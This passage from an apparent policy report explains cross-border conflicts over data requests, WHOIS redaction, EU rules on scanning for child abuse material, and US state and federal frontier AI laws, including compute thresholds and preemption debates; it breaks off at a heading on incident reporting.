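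If the company finds both a basis and a ground, the two countries' laws are cumulative and it can send the emails. If either is missing, the laws conflict, because withholding the emails puts the company in contempt of a US court and sending them exposes it to an EU fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

The company could try to persuade the prosecutors to use a mutual legal assistance treaty. The US Justice Department would then ask the German authorities for the emails, and the company would hand them over under a German order. This process is slow. In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama found that foreign requests to the United States under such treaties took about ten months on average.

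The company can also ask the US court to cancel or narrow the warrant. The CLOUD Act created a special motion for this, but only for conflicts with the laws of countries that have an agreement with the United States under the Act. The EU has been negotiating one since 2019. Without an agreement, judges fall back on comity, the practice of respecting other countries' laws where they can. In a 1987 case about documents in France, *Aérospatiale*, the Supreme Court listed what they should weigh:

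- how important the information is to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- which country's interests would suffer more.

The court also held that a foreign blocking law does not take away an American judge's power to order disclosure. In the Munich case, the German suspect and the available treaty count in the company's favour. If the software has shut down American hospitals, the prosecutors have a strong argument too.

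### The same order for data in Shanghai

If the provider stores the emails in Shanghai, they fall under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021, which forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese authorities' approval. The article covers both personal and non-personal data. The company can apply for approval or refer the prosecutors to the treaty between the two countries, but the law has no two-step test that would let it decide for itself that disclosure is justified. The maximum fine is 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and the authorities can also revoke a business licence.

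American judges have overridden Chinese objections. In 2019, before Article 36 existed, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day on each of three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records for an investigation into North Korean finances. The banks argued that Chinese law required the United States to request the records through the treaty, but China's poor record of answering such requests weakened their case. At that rate, a bank would owe as much after two weeks as the largest fine under Article 36.

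In April 2026, China's State Council issued its Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction. According to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), the regulations target foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's interests or those of its citizens and organisations. China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026) lists the main instruments as injunctions against enforcement, a "malicious entity list" and civil remedies. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Ministry of Commerce has since issued its first blocking order, against US sanctions.

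Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes the regulations as an expansion of tools that China has built since 2020. Zheng, Ying and colleagues, at a Chinese law firm, include foreign court orders among the measures that can bring companies into conflict with Chinese law. If Chinese officials judged the US warrant improper, a provider that obeyed it might therefore face a lawsuit in China as well as a fine.

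### How an agreement removes the conflict

In a CLOUD Act agreement, two countries agree in advance to lift the legal barriers that would stop a provider from complying with the other country's orders. The agreement between the United Kingdom and the United States took effect in October 2022. Until then, the Stored Communications Act barred an American company from giving British police the contents of a suspect's messages, so the police had to request them through the treaty. Now, once a judge has approved an order, the police can send it straight to the company, and US law permits the company to comply.

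Each country keeps its own rules on when the police may read messages but accepts the other's procedure as good enough within agreed limits, a form of mutual recognition. The agreement covers only serious crime, meaning offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. British orders cannot target Americans or anyone in the United States. US orders cannot target people in the United Kingdom, so the agreement would not help the American prosecutors if the malware seller lived in London. By October 2024, Britain had made about 20,000 requests and the United States 63, presumably because most large providers are American.

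### Foreign surveillance and the Schrems rulings

Europe's restrictions on data transfers help protect people from foreign surveillance. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that US intelligence agencies were collecting data from large internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to a country where those agencies could read it. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the legal arrangement for transfers to the US in 2015, and its replacement in 2020. In the second ruling, the judges found that US surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective remedy against it in American courts. A third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, began in 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and the challenger appealed.

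Other governments defend their laws in similar terms. Official Chinese commentary presents the 2026 regulations as a defence against foreign interference, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The US Justice Department fears that hostile states could use Americans' health and location data for blackmail or espionage. These fears are reasonable, and individuals can do little about a foreign intelligence service without their government's help.

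The laws also apply to requests unrelated to spying. The European Data Protection Board counts foreign regulators of medicines and medical devices among the authorities whose requests Article 48 covers.

### Domain-registration records

Anyone who registers an internet domain gives a name, postal address, email address and phone number to a registrar, the company that sells the domain. Until May 2018, a public lookup system called WHOIS usually displayed these details. Security investigators relied on it because criminals often register hundreds of domains at once, so they can switch to another when one is blocked. An investigator who found one phishing site could look up the email address behind it, search for other domains registered with that address, and block them before the criminals used them. Even a false name was useful if the criminals reused it.

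When the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, registrars began to hide contact details under a Temporary Specification from ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates domain names. Technical data, such as the date of registration, stayed public. Investigators had to ask the registrar for the rest, one record at a time.

Two industry associations that fight phishing and spam surveyed investigators about the change. *ICANN GDPR and WHOIS Users Survey* (Piscitello, 2018) analysed 327 responses four months after it took effect. Because of the missing details, 49 per cent of respondents used WHOIS less and another 13 per cent stopped using it. The share who made more than 100 queries a day fell from 26 to 15 per cent. Some defenders blocked entire top-level domains (the equivalent of blocking everything ending in .com) because they could no longer tell which addresses belonged to criminals.

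*ICANN, GDPR, and the WHOIS* (Weissinger, Piscitello and Wilson, 2021) repeated the survey with 277 respondents. Ninety-four per cent said that the missing details hampered their attempts to link domains to the people behind them, and over 70 per cent said that responses to threats now took unacceptably long. About 65 per cent needed an answer within a day when dealing with phishing or malware, but ICANN's plan for a new disclosure system allowed registrars up to ten business days. CircleID's *Consistency, Urgency, and Transparency Needed for Registrant Data Requests* (2020) reports that registrars met only 27 per cent of 243 requests in early 2020. Those figures came from users of a commercial tool for sending such requests, so the publisher had a commercial interest in the findings.

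The surveys also have weaknesses. Their organisers sent invitations to mailing lists with several thousand members, and at most 13 per cent replied. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, and Piscitello's margin of error (about 5 percentage points) does not allow for this. Lawyers and intellectual property specialists made up a much larger share of respondents in 2021 than in 2018, which makes the two surveys hard to compare. Both associations were lobbying ICANN for better access. Above all, the surveys recorded opinions and did not measure how long attacks lasted or how many people they harmed. Investigators clearly lost a useful tool, but the resulting harm to victims is unknown.

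There was also a good reason to hide some of the records, because the old system exposed the home address and phone number of anyone who ran a personal website under their own name, unless they used a service that masked these details. Marby (2021), then ICANN's chief executive, replied to the second survey that the Temporary Specification, by limiting who could see personal data, had preserved as much of WHOIS as the GDPR allowed. Neylon (2018), in *APWG & M3AAWG Survey on Whois Challenges in InfoSec*, doubted that the associations' requests were compatible with the GDPR.

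However, registrars hid far more than the law required. The GDPR protects people, not companies, and does not cover every registrant in the world. According to figures from the consultancy Interisle, published by CircleID (2021), registrars had hidden the contact data for 57.3 per cent of domains, but only about 11.5 per cent of domains may have belonged to people whom the GDPR protects. On those numbers, at least four in five of the hidden records did not need hiding. Interisle is not a neutral party, because Piscitello worked there. Still, the finding is believable because registrars risked a large fine for wrongly publishing a record and little for wrongly hiding one.

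Piscitello recommended a compromise in which registrars would publish a hash of each contact detail. A hash function turns an email address into a string that nobody can turn back into the address, and the same address always gives the same string. An investigator could therefore see that two domains had the same owner without learning who it was. The protection is incomplete, since anyone who guesses an address can compute its hash and look for a match.

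The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires domain registrars to publish registration data that is not personal and to answer legitimate requests for the rest within 72 hours.

### Facebook's pause in scanning messages

In the other case, privacy law stopped the information before it reached a border. Many messaging services check the images that users send against a database of known child abuse material, using hashes designed to match even after small changes to a picture. American companies report matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US charity that acts as a clearing house and makes the reports available to police in the country concerned. German police may therefore learn about a child in Hamburg from an American company's report to NCMEC.

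On 21 December 2020, a new definition in EU telecoms law brought messaging and web email under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications and has no exception for scanning messages to detect child abuse. Facebook switched off some of its detection tools for messages in the EU. It said it had no choice, according to the BBC's *Facebook child abuse detection hit by new EU rules*. Users could still report messages, and nothing changed for public posts or in the United Kingdom. Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox and Yubo considered the law ambiguous and kept scanning.

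NCMEC (2022) found that reports about the EU fell by 46 per cent in the first three weeks after that date, and by 58 per cent over the first 18 weeks. Reports made available to EU countries fell from 1,046,350 in 2020 to 555,831 in 2021, while the worldwide total rose by 35 per cent. If the EU figure had risen at the same rate, it would have reached about 1.4 million.

The timing suggests that Facebook's decision was the cause, and the BBC said the overwhelming majority of reports came from Facebook. Later figures support this. The number of images, videos and other files in reports about the EU fell from 4.3 million in 2020 to 1.8 million in 2021. It then rose to 5.2 million in 2022, the first full year scanning was legal again, according to NCMEC data in the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025).

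The law does not explain the whole drop. NCMEC warns that many factors affect the totals, and by 2024 the number of files had fallen again to 2.7 million, although scanning was still legal. The EU's temporary exemption for scanning took effect in August 2021, but NCMEC's *Briefly* notes that the decline continued through the rest of that year. After the exemption passed, the campaign group ECPAT International complained that Facebook had still not resumed scanning. Months earlier, Facebook's *Position on the draft Interim CSAM derogation* (2021) had argued that unresolved problems in the text would make voluntary detection harder.

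Losing a report also does not necessarily leave a child unprotected, because people share some images thousands of times, and police and NCMEC disagree about how many reports are useful. Swiss police said that just under 10 per cent of about 9,000 reports they received in a year were criminally relevant. NCMEC's analysts re-examined the 2020 reports to Switzerland and estimated that at least 63 per cent of those based on images contained graphic abuse. Both figures may be right, because the police counted all reports and applied Swiss criminal law, while NCMEC counted only reports with images and applied its own definition.

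### The case against scanning, and the law today

Critics object that scanning treats every user as a suspect. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or one in 370,000. Critics also fear that governments could use the same tools to scan for political speech, and that errors lead to false accusations.

The error rates in the European Commission's report are hard to compare because each company calculated them differently. In 2024, human reviewers at Google rejected 0.54 per cent of the items its software had flagged. Meta, Facebook's parent company, reported 0.12 per cent, but it counted only decisions it reversed after a user appealed. Yubo, a social app for young people, reported 13 per cent for software that looks for new images and for adults grooming children. Services will need more software of this kind, because matching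 images against a database of known ones cannot detect an image that an AI model has just made. NCMEC's reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024.

The Commission concluded that the data were not good enough to determine whether the exemption was proportionate, but it saw no sign that it was disproportionate and said voluntary reporting had helped protect many children. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer calls it reckless to make the exemption permanent on such evidence and notes that the Commission could not link scanning to convictions. The same poor records also make it impossible to say how many children the 2020 pause harmed.

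The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, when EU lawmakers failed to agree on an extension. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reports that Meta, Google, Microsoft and Snapchat announced they would continue scanning. Lawyers told Tar (2026), in *Platforms face EU legal 'gray zone' to continue scanning*, that the companies were in a legal "gray area". Meta, then called Facebook, had stopped scanning during a similar gap in 2020, so what reached the police depended partly on how much legal risk a company was willing to take.

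A new exemption has applied since 31 July 2026 and runs until 3 April 2028, according to the IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety*, a campaign page by a British charity that works to remove such images. Scanning remains voluntary. The *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) excludes audio and all end-to-end encrypted messages. A person must confirm a suspected new image or grooming attempt before the company reports it, and the company must delete the data within 12 months. The permanent law that the Commission proposed in 2022 is still under negotiation.

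### AI safety data under these laws

Much of the information that helps people make AI systems safer, such as test scores or descriptions of tricks that defeat a model's safeguards, contains no personal data. Privacy laws usually don't restrict sending such information across borders, though China could still class some of it as important data. The laws in this section matter most for three other types of record.

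User logs are the safety information most exposed to these laws. If someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the evidence is the conversation and the account and payment details. The GDPR treats all of this as personal data when it concerns a person in the EU. It gives stricter protection to information about health, politics and sex lives, which people also share with chatbots. An American company can usually send European logs to its headquarters under the Data Privacy Framework or standard contract terms. A Chinese company cannot give logs stored in China to foreign police without approval. It is less clear whether this restriction applies to a foreign AI safety institute without enforcement powers, because Article 36 of China's Data Security Law mentions only judicial and law enforcement bodies. The EU's rules on private messages probably do not cover a person's conversation with a chatbot,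 but they would cover an AI system that scans messages between users.

A growing number of laws require AI companies to file incident records, which often contain details about victims. A company can usually remove names before it sends a record abroad, though this makes the investigators' work somewhat harder. The experience with WHOIS suggests that cautious companies will remove too much, and the lost details may be the ones that link two incidents to the same person. Companies could preserve that link by exchanging hashes of account details, though this has the weakness already described.

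Medical test sets can fall under EU, US and Chinese data laws, and anonymising them does not always exempt them. Suppose a hospital has breast scans from 20,000 patients for testing a cancer-detection model. A hospital in the EU could export the scans once nobody can identify the patients, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. An American hospital could not license the same number of anonymised scans to a Chinese company, because the US rule covers anonymised health data on more than 10,000 people. The rule exempts some data needed to approve medicines and medical devices and monitor their safety, but it has no exemption specifically for AI safety tests. A Chinese hospital would need a government security assessment to export identifiable scans.

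The hospital can often avoid the transfer by running the model on its own computers and sending out only the scores, if the developer allows the model to be sent there. A regulator who needs to read the logs of a particular incident cannot avoid the transfer this way. The agreements that remove legal conflicts for the police do not help the regulator, because they cover serious crime and not safety inspections.

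## State AI laws in the United States

Rules can also differ within one country. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so states have been writing their own. In November 2025, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" to replace "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

AI laws vary from state to state in some areas, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. But for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, three states have passed almost the same law, and a developer can obey all three at once. Congress is considering whether to add a federal law to those three or replace them with one.

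### The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and the legislature adopted those changes in March 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* compares the California law with both versions of the New York bill.

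Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Most of the law applies from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the duties to publish a safety framework and hire auditors apply in a second stage. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives January 2028 as the date for the audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as first passed | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
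|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for training | As in California, except for university research and models with no link to New York | As in California |
| What they publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A safety protocol | As in California | As in California |
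| Harm that counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | As in California | As in California |
| Distinctive duty | Protection for whistleblowers | No release of models that pose an unreasonable risk | A statement of ownership, filed with the state | A yearly independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

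The laws now in place require any company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model to publish a report before releasing one. The report must cover the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of risk assessments. A company with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what level of risk would make it act, and how it protects the model from theft. The framework must also cover models that only the company's own staff use. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details.

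None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk for models. Each company chooses its own limits, and the state can penalise it for breaking its published commitments.

A risk is catastrophic only if the model would foreseeably contribute to harm on the scale shown in the table, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human involvement, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. If a chatbot helped thousands of separate fraudsters steal $2 billion in total, that would probably not count, because no single theft would be large enough and people would have directed each one.

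### What the New York amendment changed

The amendment removed the largest differences between the New York and California laws. New York's first version had its own test for which companies it covered and its own concept of "critical harm", which had to be a probable consequence of what the developer did. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The amendment dropped this ban, which California's law does not have, and cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent.

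New York's act differs from California's SB 53 in other ways. It does not protect whistleblowers, and it requires large developers to tell the state's Department of Financial Services who owns them, update that statement at least every two years and help pay for the programme. The act applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no such limit. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this makes New York's act more likely to survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening trade with other states. The two states also set different deadlines for reporting incidents.

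Illinois goes further than either. Its act requires a yearly audit, in which an outside body checks whether the developer complies with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It also requires stronger internal channels for whistleblowers and bars cities and counties from making AI rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

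Levi and colleagues call the result an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". The second description fits the frontier laws better, because they share their main definitions and thresholds. The states copied these from one another, without a treaty or a federal statute.

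State laws converged on the milder approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state bills with the EU's AI Act, finds that the strictest state proposals failed and that those that became law mirror what the industry already does. In aligning with California, New York lost a power to keep dangerous models off the market, which is a substantive protection rather than duplicate paperwork.

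The alignment may not last either. New York's Department of Financial Services can add publication and reporting requirements by regulation. On 18 November 2026, California released recommendations for state-set baseline safety standards, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The recommendations are not yet law, but if only California adopts them, developers there will have to meet the state's standards as well as those they write themselves.

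### Compute thresholds

All three states identify frontier models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a law's duties apply. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers can estimate the total for a training run with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software calculates how to correct the model.

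A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, was trained with about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, but the state laws in California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses 10²⁶ for its safety duties. The developer of a model this size would have to notify the European Commission, but regulators in California, New York and South Korea might never learn of the model.

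Later training can push a model over the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, because SB 53 counts the compute used for it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, has a similar clause that covers "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". The model in the example is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP below the threshold, so training it on another 27 trillion tokens would put it just over.

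The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model generates answers, and training then makes the good ones more likely. Suppose the developer trains on 25 trillion tokens of these answers. This takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and brings the total to 9.6 × 10²⁵, just under the 10²⁶ threshold. Generating the answers takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which adds 2 × 10²⁵ and brings the total to 1.16 × 10²⁶. Whether the law applies then depends on whether generating the answers is part of the "computing for" reinforcement learning. The wording suggests that it is, but two developers could count the same work differently and both believe they were right.

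The rules also differ for a company that modifies someone else's model. Suppose a start-up takes an open model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trains it further with another 2 × 10²⁴. Read literally, the American definition counts both amounts, so the start-up has produced a frontier model even though it did only about 2 per cent of the total computation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation.

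Compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A trillion-parameter model that uses 40 billion at a time needs 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower thresholds over time. The European Commission can change its threshold and can designate models below it. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would let officials raise the American threshold but not lower it, although it would require them to consider advances in efficiency.

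### Colorado's law on automated decisions

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on AI systems that make or strongly influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing, insurance and healthcare. The act, SB 24-205, applied regardless of the size of the model. It required the developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended disadvantages for groups such as ethnic minorities or older people. A bank that used AI to turn down loan applications would have had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact every year, tell applicants it was using AI, explain each refusal and, where feasible, offer an appeal to a human.

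The act never took effect in that form. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators in a letter to revise it. In 2025 they failed to agree on changes and delayed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act, arguing that it violated freedom of speech, and the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side. In May the legislature replaced the act with a narrower one, due to start in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments but keeps the notices, the explanations and the human review. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from October 2026, still calls Colorado the test case in the dispute between the states and Washington.

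Other states have not copied Colorado's law the way New York and Illinois copied SB 53. Texas forbids only intentional AI discrimination. Illinois forbids employers to use AI with a discriminatory effect, even if the effect is unintended. New York City requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of hiring software and publish the results.

Suppose a hiring tool selects 40 per cent of the men who apply and 30 per cent of the women. In New York City, the employer would publish the ratio between the two rates, 0.75, and could keep using the tool. In Illinois, the same ratio might be evidence of a violation. In Texas, the ratio alone would not be enough to prove a violation of the state's AI law.

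Several factors likely explain why the frontier laws converged and the laws on automated decisions did not. The frontier laws apply to a handful of companies, most of which had already published safety frameworks. Laws on automated decisions apply to banks, employers, landlords and hospitals, which states already regulate in different ways. Legislators writing these laws must also decide when an unequal result is unfair. Americans disagree about that more than they do about whether an AI model should help someone build a biological weapon.

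### Conflicts and costs

The three frontier laws are cumulative by the test in the first section. A developer can include everything the three states require in one framework, file New York's ownership statement, hire an auditor for Illinois, and extend whistleblower protection to all its staff. Even the ban in the first version of the RAISE Act would have been compatible with the other laws, because no state requires a company to release a model. The hiring rules are also cumulative. An employer that avoids discriminatory effects everywhere complies with Illinois law, and Texas allows employers to be more careful than its law requires.

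The strongest claim of a true conflict concerns Colorado. President Trump's December 2025 executive order, Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, warned that Colorado's act might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects. It also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output. If a state required a company to alter a true answer and federal law forbade the change, the company could not comply with both.

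Colorado's original AI act did not prescribe any particular output. A lender could have kept the model's estimate of a borrower's risk but given it less weight, or looked for a model that predicted as well with less effect on protected groups. A state rule could conflict with federal law if a company could satisfy it only by setting different pass marks for different racial groups to equalise its results, since that might break the federal law against treating people differently by race. Colorado's standard of reasonable care made such a conflict unlikely, and the replacement act removes the duty that raised the problem.

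The objection to cumulative rules is therefore their cost, and there is little evidence of how large it is. The sponsors of the federal bills want to spare developers a patchwork of state laws, but their summaries of the bills do not estimate what that patchwork costs.

The burden of complying with separate state laws depends on the number of states and the developer's revenue. As a rough calculation, if filings, audits and legal advice cost a frontier developer $2 million a year for each state, complying in three states would cost a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold 1.2 per cent of its revenue. Complying in fifty states would cost it 20 per cent, a serious burden, though a company that reused its documents would pay less. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, complying in fifty states would cost only 1 per cent.

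The burden is heavier when a law applies to firms of every size. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, complains that California's AB 2013 requires start-ups and open-source developers, as well as the largest companies, to post summaries of their training data. Laws on automated decisions pose the same problem for a small employer that recruits in several states and has no legal department.

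### The December 2025 order and the June 2026 draft

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state laws by statute, but a president cannot cancel them by executive order. The first attempt to preempt state AI laws failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

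The December 2025 order set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that enforce laws the administration considers excessive. It also directed officials to work with Congress on a federal framework, and the White House later published its own outline of one. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes the outline's central argument, that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety under the outline.

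In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have made the main duties of the state frontier laws federal. It would also have required large developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence, to judge whether their precautions against catastrophe were good enough. This was a new kind of check, because an Illinois auditor assesses only whether a company complies with that state's act, and a company with weak precautions could still pass.

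In exchange, the draft would have displaced every state law that specifically targets the development of AI models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office lists the exceptions, which include general laws, common-law claims and rules on how people use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could preempt all three frontier laws. The draft would also have displaced AB 2013 and part of a California law on labels for AI-generated content. The preemption would have expired after three years, which Trahan's office presented as a way to make Congress revisit the subject.

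The draft did not satisfy advocates of stricter rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but considered its preemption so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

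### The FRONTIER Act

The same two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies it as H.R. 9925 and describes its aim as uniform national standards. The bill keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but classifies companies by spending as well as revenue. A large developer has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A very large one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

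This would change which companies have the heavier duties. A start-up that has spent $2 billion but earned only $100 million is not covered by most of the state laws but would count as large under the FRONTIER Act. A company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years is large under the state laws but would not be under the bill.

Under the bill, large developers would publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers would also need a verification organisation, which would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This comparison is difficult because nobody has good estimates of either probability for a new model. A sufficiently useful model could also pass despite a considerable risk.

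Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The single federal rule would be stricter in these respects than the state laws it replaced.

The bill would preempt state law on three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. State whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside all three subjects, and AB 2013 probably would too. But the July bill, unlike the June draft, set no expiry date for its preemption.

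Its ban on states enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers is also ambiguous. SB 53 would remain enforceable if "new" means later than the federal act, but not if it means additional to the federal duties. The summary makes clear that the sponsors meant the second, but a court would start from the text.

The other problem is that the clause on incident reporting would leave a gap in protection. It would stop states from requiring reports about "an AI model" of any size, but federal reporting duties would apply only to frontier models. If a smaller medical or industrial model failed dangerously, a state could require the hospital or factory to report it, but generally not the company that built the model.

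On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated version of the bill. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised the full text later.

### A federal minimum or a single rule

On the same day, two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline of a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act. It would also require safety frameworks and incident reports and allow the government to stop a dangerous model in an emergency. It differs mainly in how it treats the states. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

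If all rules could be ranked on one scale of strictness, with F for the federal rule and S₁ to S₅₀ for the states' rules, a company that sells the same model nationwide would have to meet

max(F, S₁, S₂, …, S₅₀)

under a federal minimum, and only F under a single rule. With a minimum, the strictest state in effect decides for the whole country.

The best argument for a single rule is that California's legislators answer to about one American in nine, yet their rules shape a product that everyone uses. The federal government also has the intelligence agencies and laboratories needed to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The political argument is that companies may accept compulsory verification and daily fines only in return for one set of rules. People in the 47 states without a frontier law would then be covered by duties that their own legislatures have not imposed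 on companies. Trahan's office adds that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standard, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure".

That safeguard would help if federal officials neglected to enforce a good rule, but not if the rule itself were too weak, because every enforcer would be applying the same one. This is the best argument for a minimum. AI is changing quickly, and three states have passed frontier laws in less than a year, while Congress has yet to pass one. Under a minimum, a state can raise the standard within one legislative session if F turns out to be too low. In a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published in September, dozens of organisations made a similar case, urging the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

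The argument for a federal minimum is stronger on the present evidence, because the state frontier AI laws do not conflict. If a company could not comply with both a state rule and a federal one, courts could already set the state rule aside because federal law prevails. A conflict between two states' rules would be harder to resolve, but Congress could override those two rules and leave other state laws in place.

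Congress could also reduce the duplication without limiting how much protection states can require, by setting common definitions and a standard way to count training computation. SB 53 already takes a similar approach by allowing California to accept a report made under a federal law in place of one required by state law, if the federal requirements are at least as strict. This mutual recognition leaves the state free to require more on other subjects.

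None of the federal proposals is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed by then will lapse. Democrats are set to hold both chambers in the next Congress. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, Klaassen and Klonick, 2026) predicts that this change could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but that the patchwork of state laws will remain.

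## Reporting one AI incident to several governments

An AI developer is often the first to learn that its model has done something dangerous, because it holds the logs. If it reports the incident to a government, the government can warn others. For a warning to reach people in another country, the developer has to notice the incident, decide that it is reportable and tell an authority, which then has to pass the news on. Laws differ on each of these steps. Some differences only add paperwork, but others mean that nobody has to report certain incidents.

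### When the clock starts

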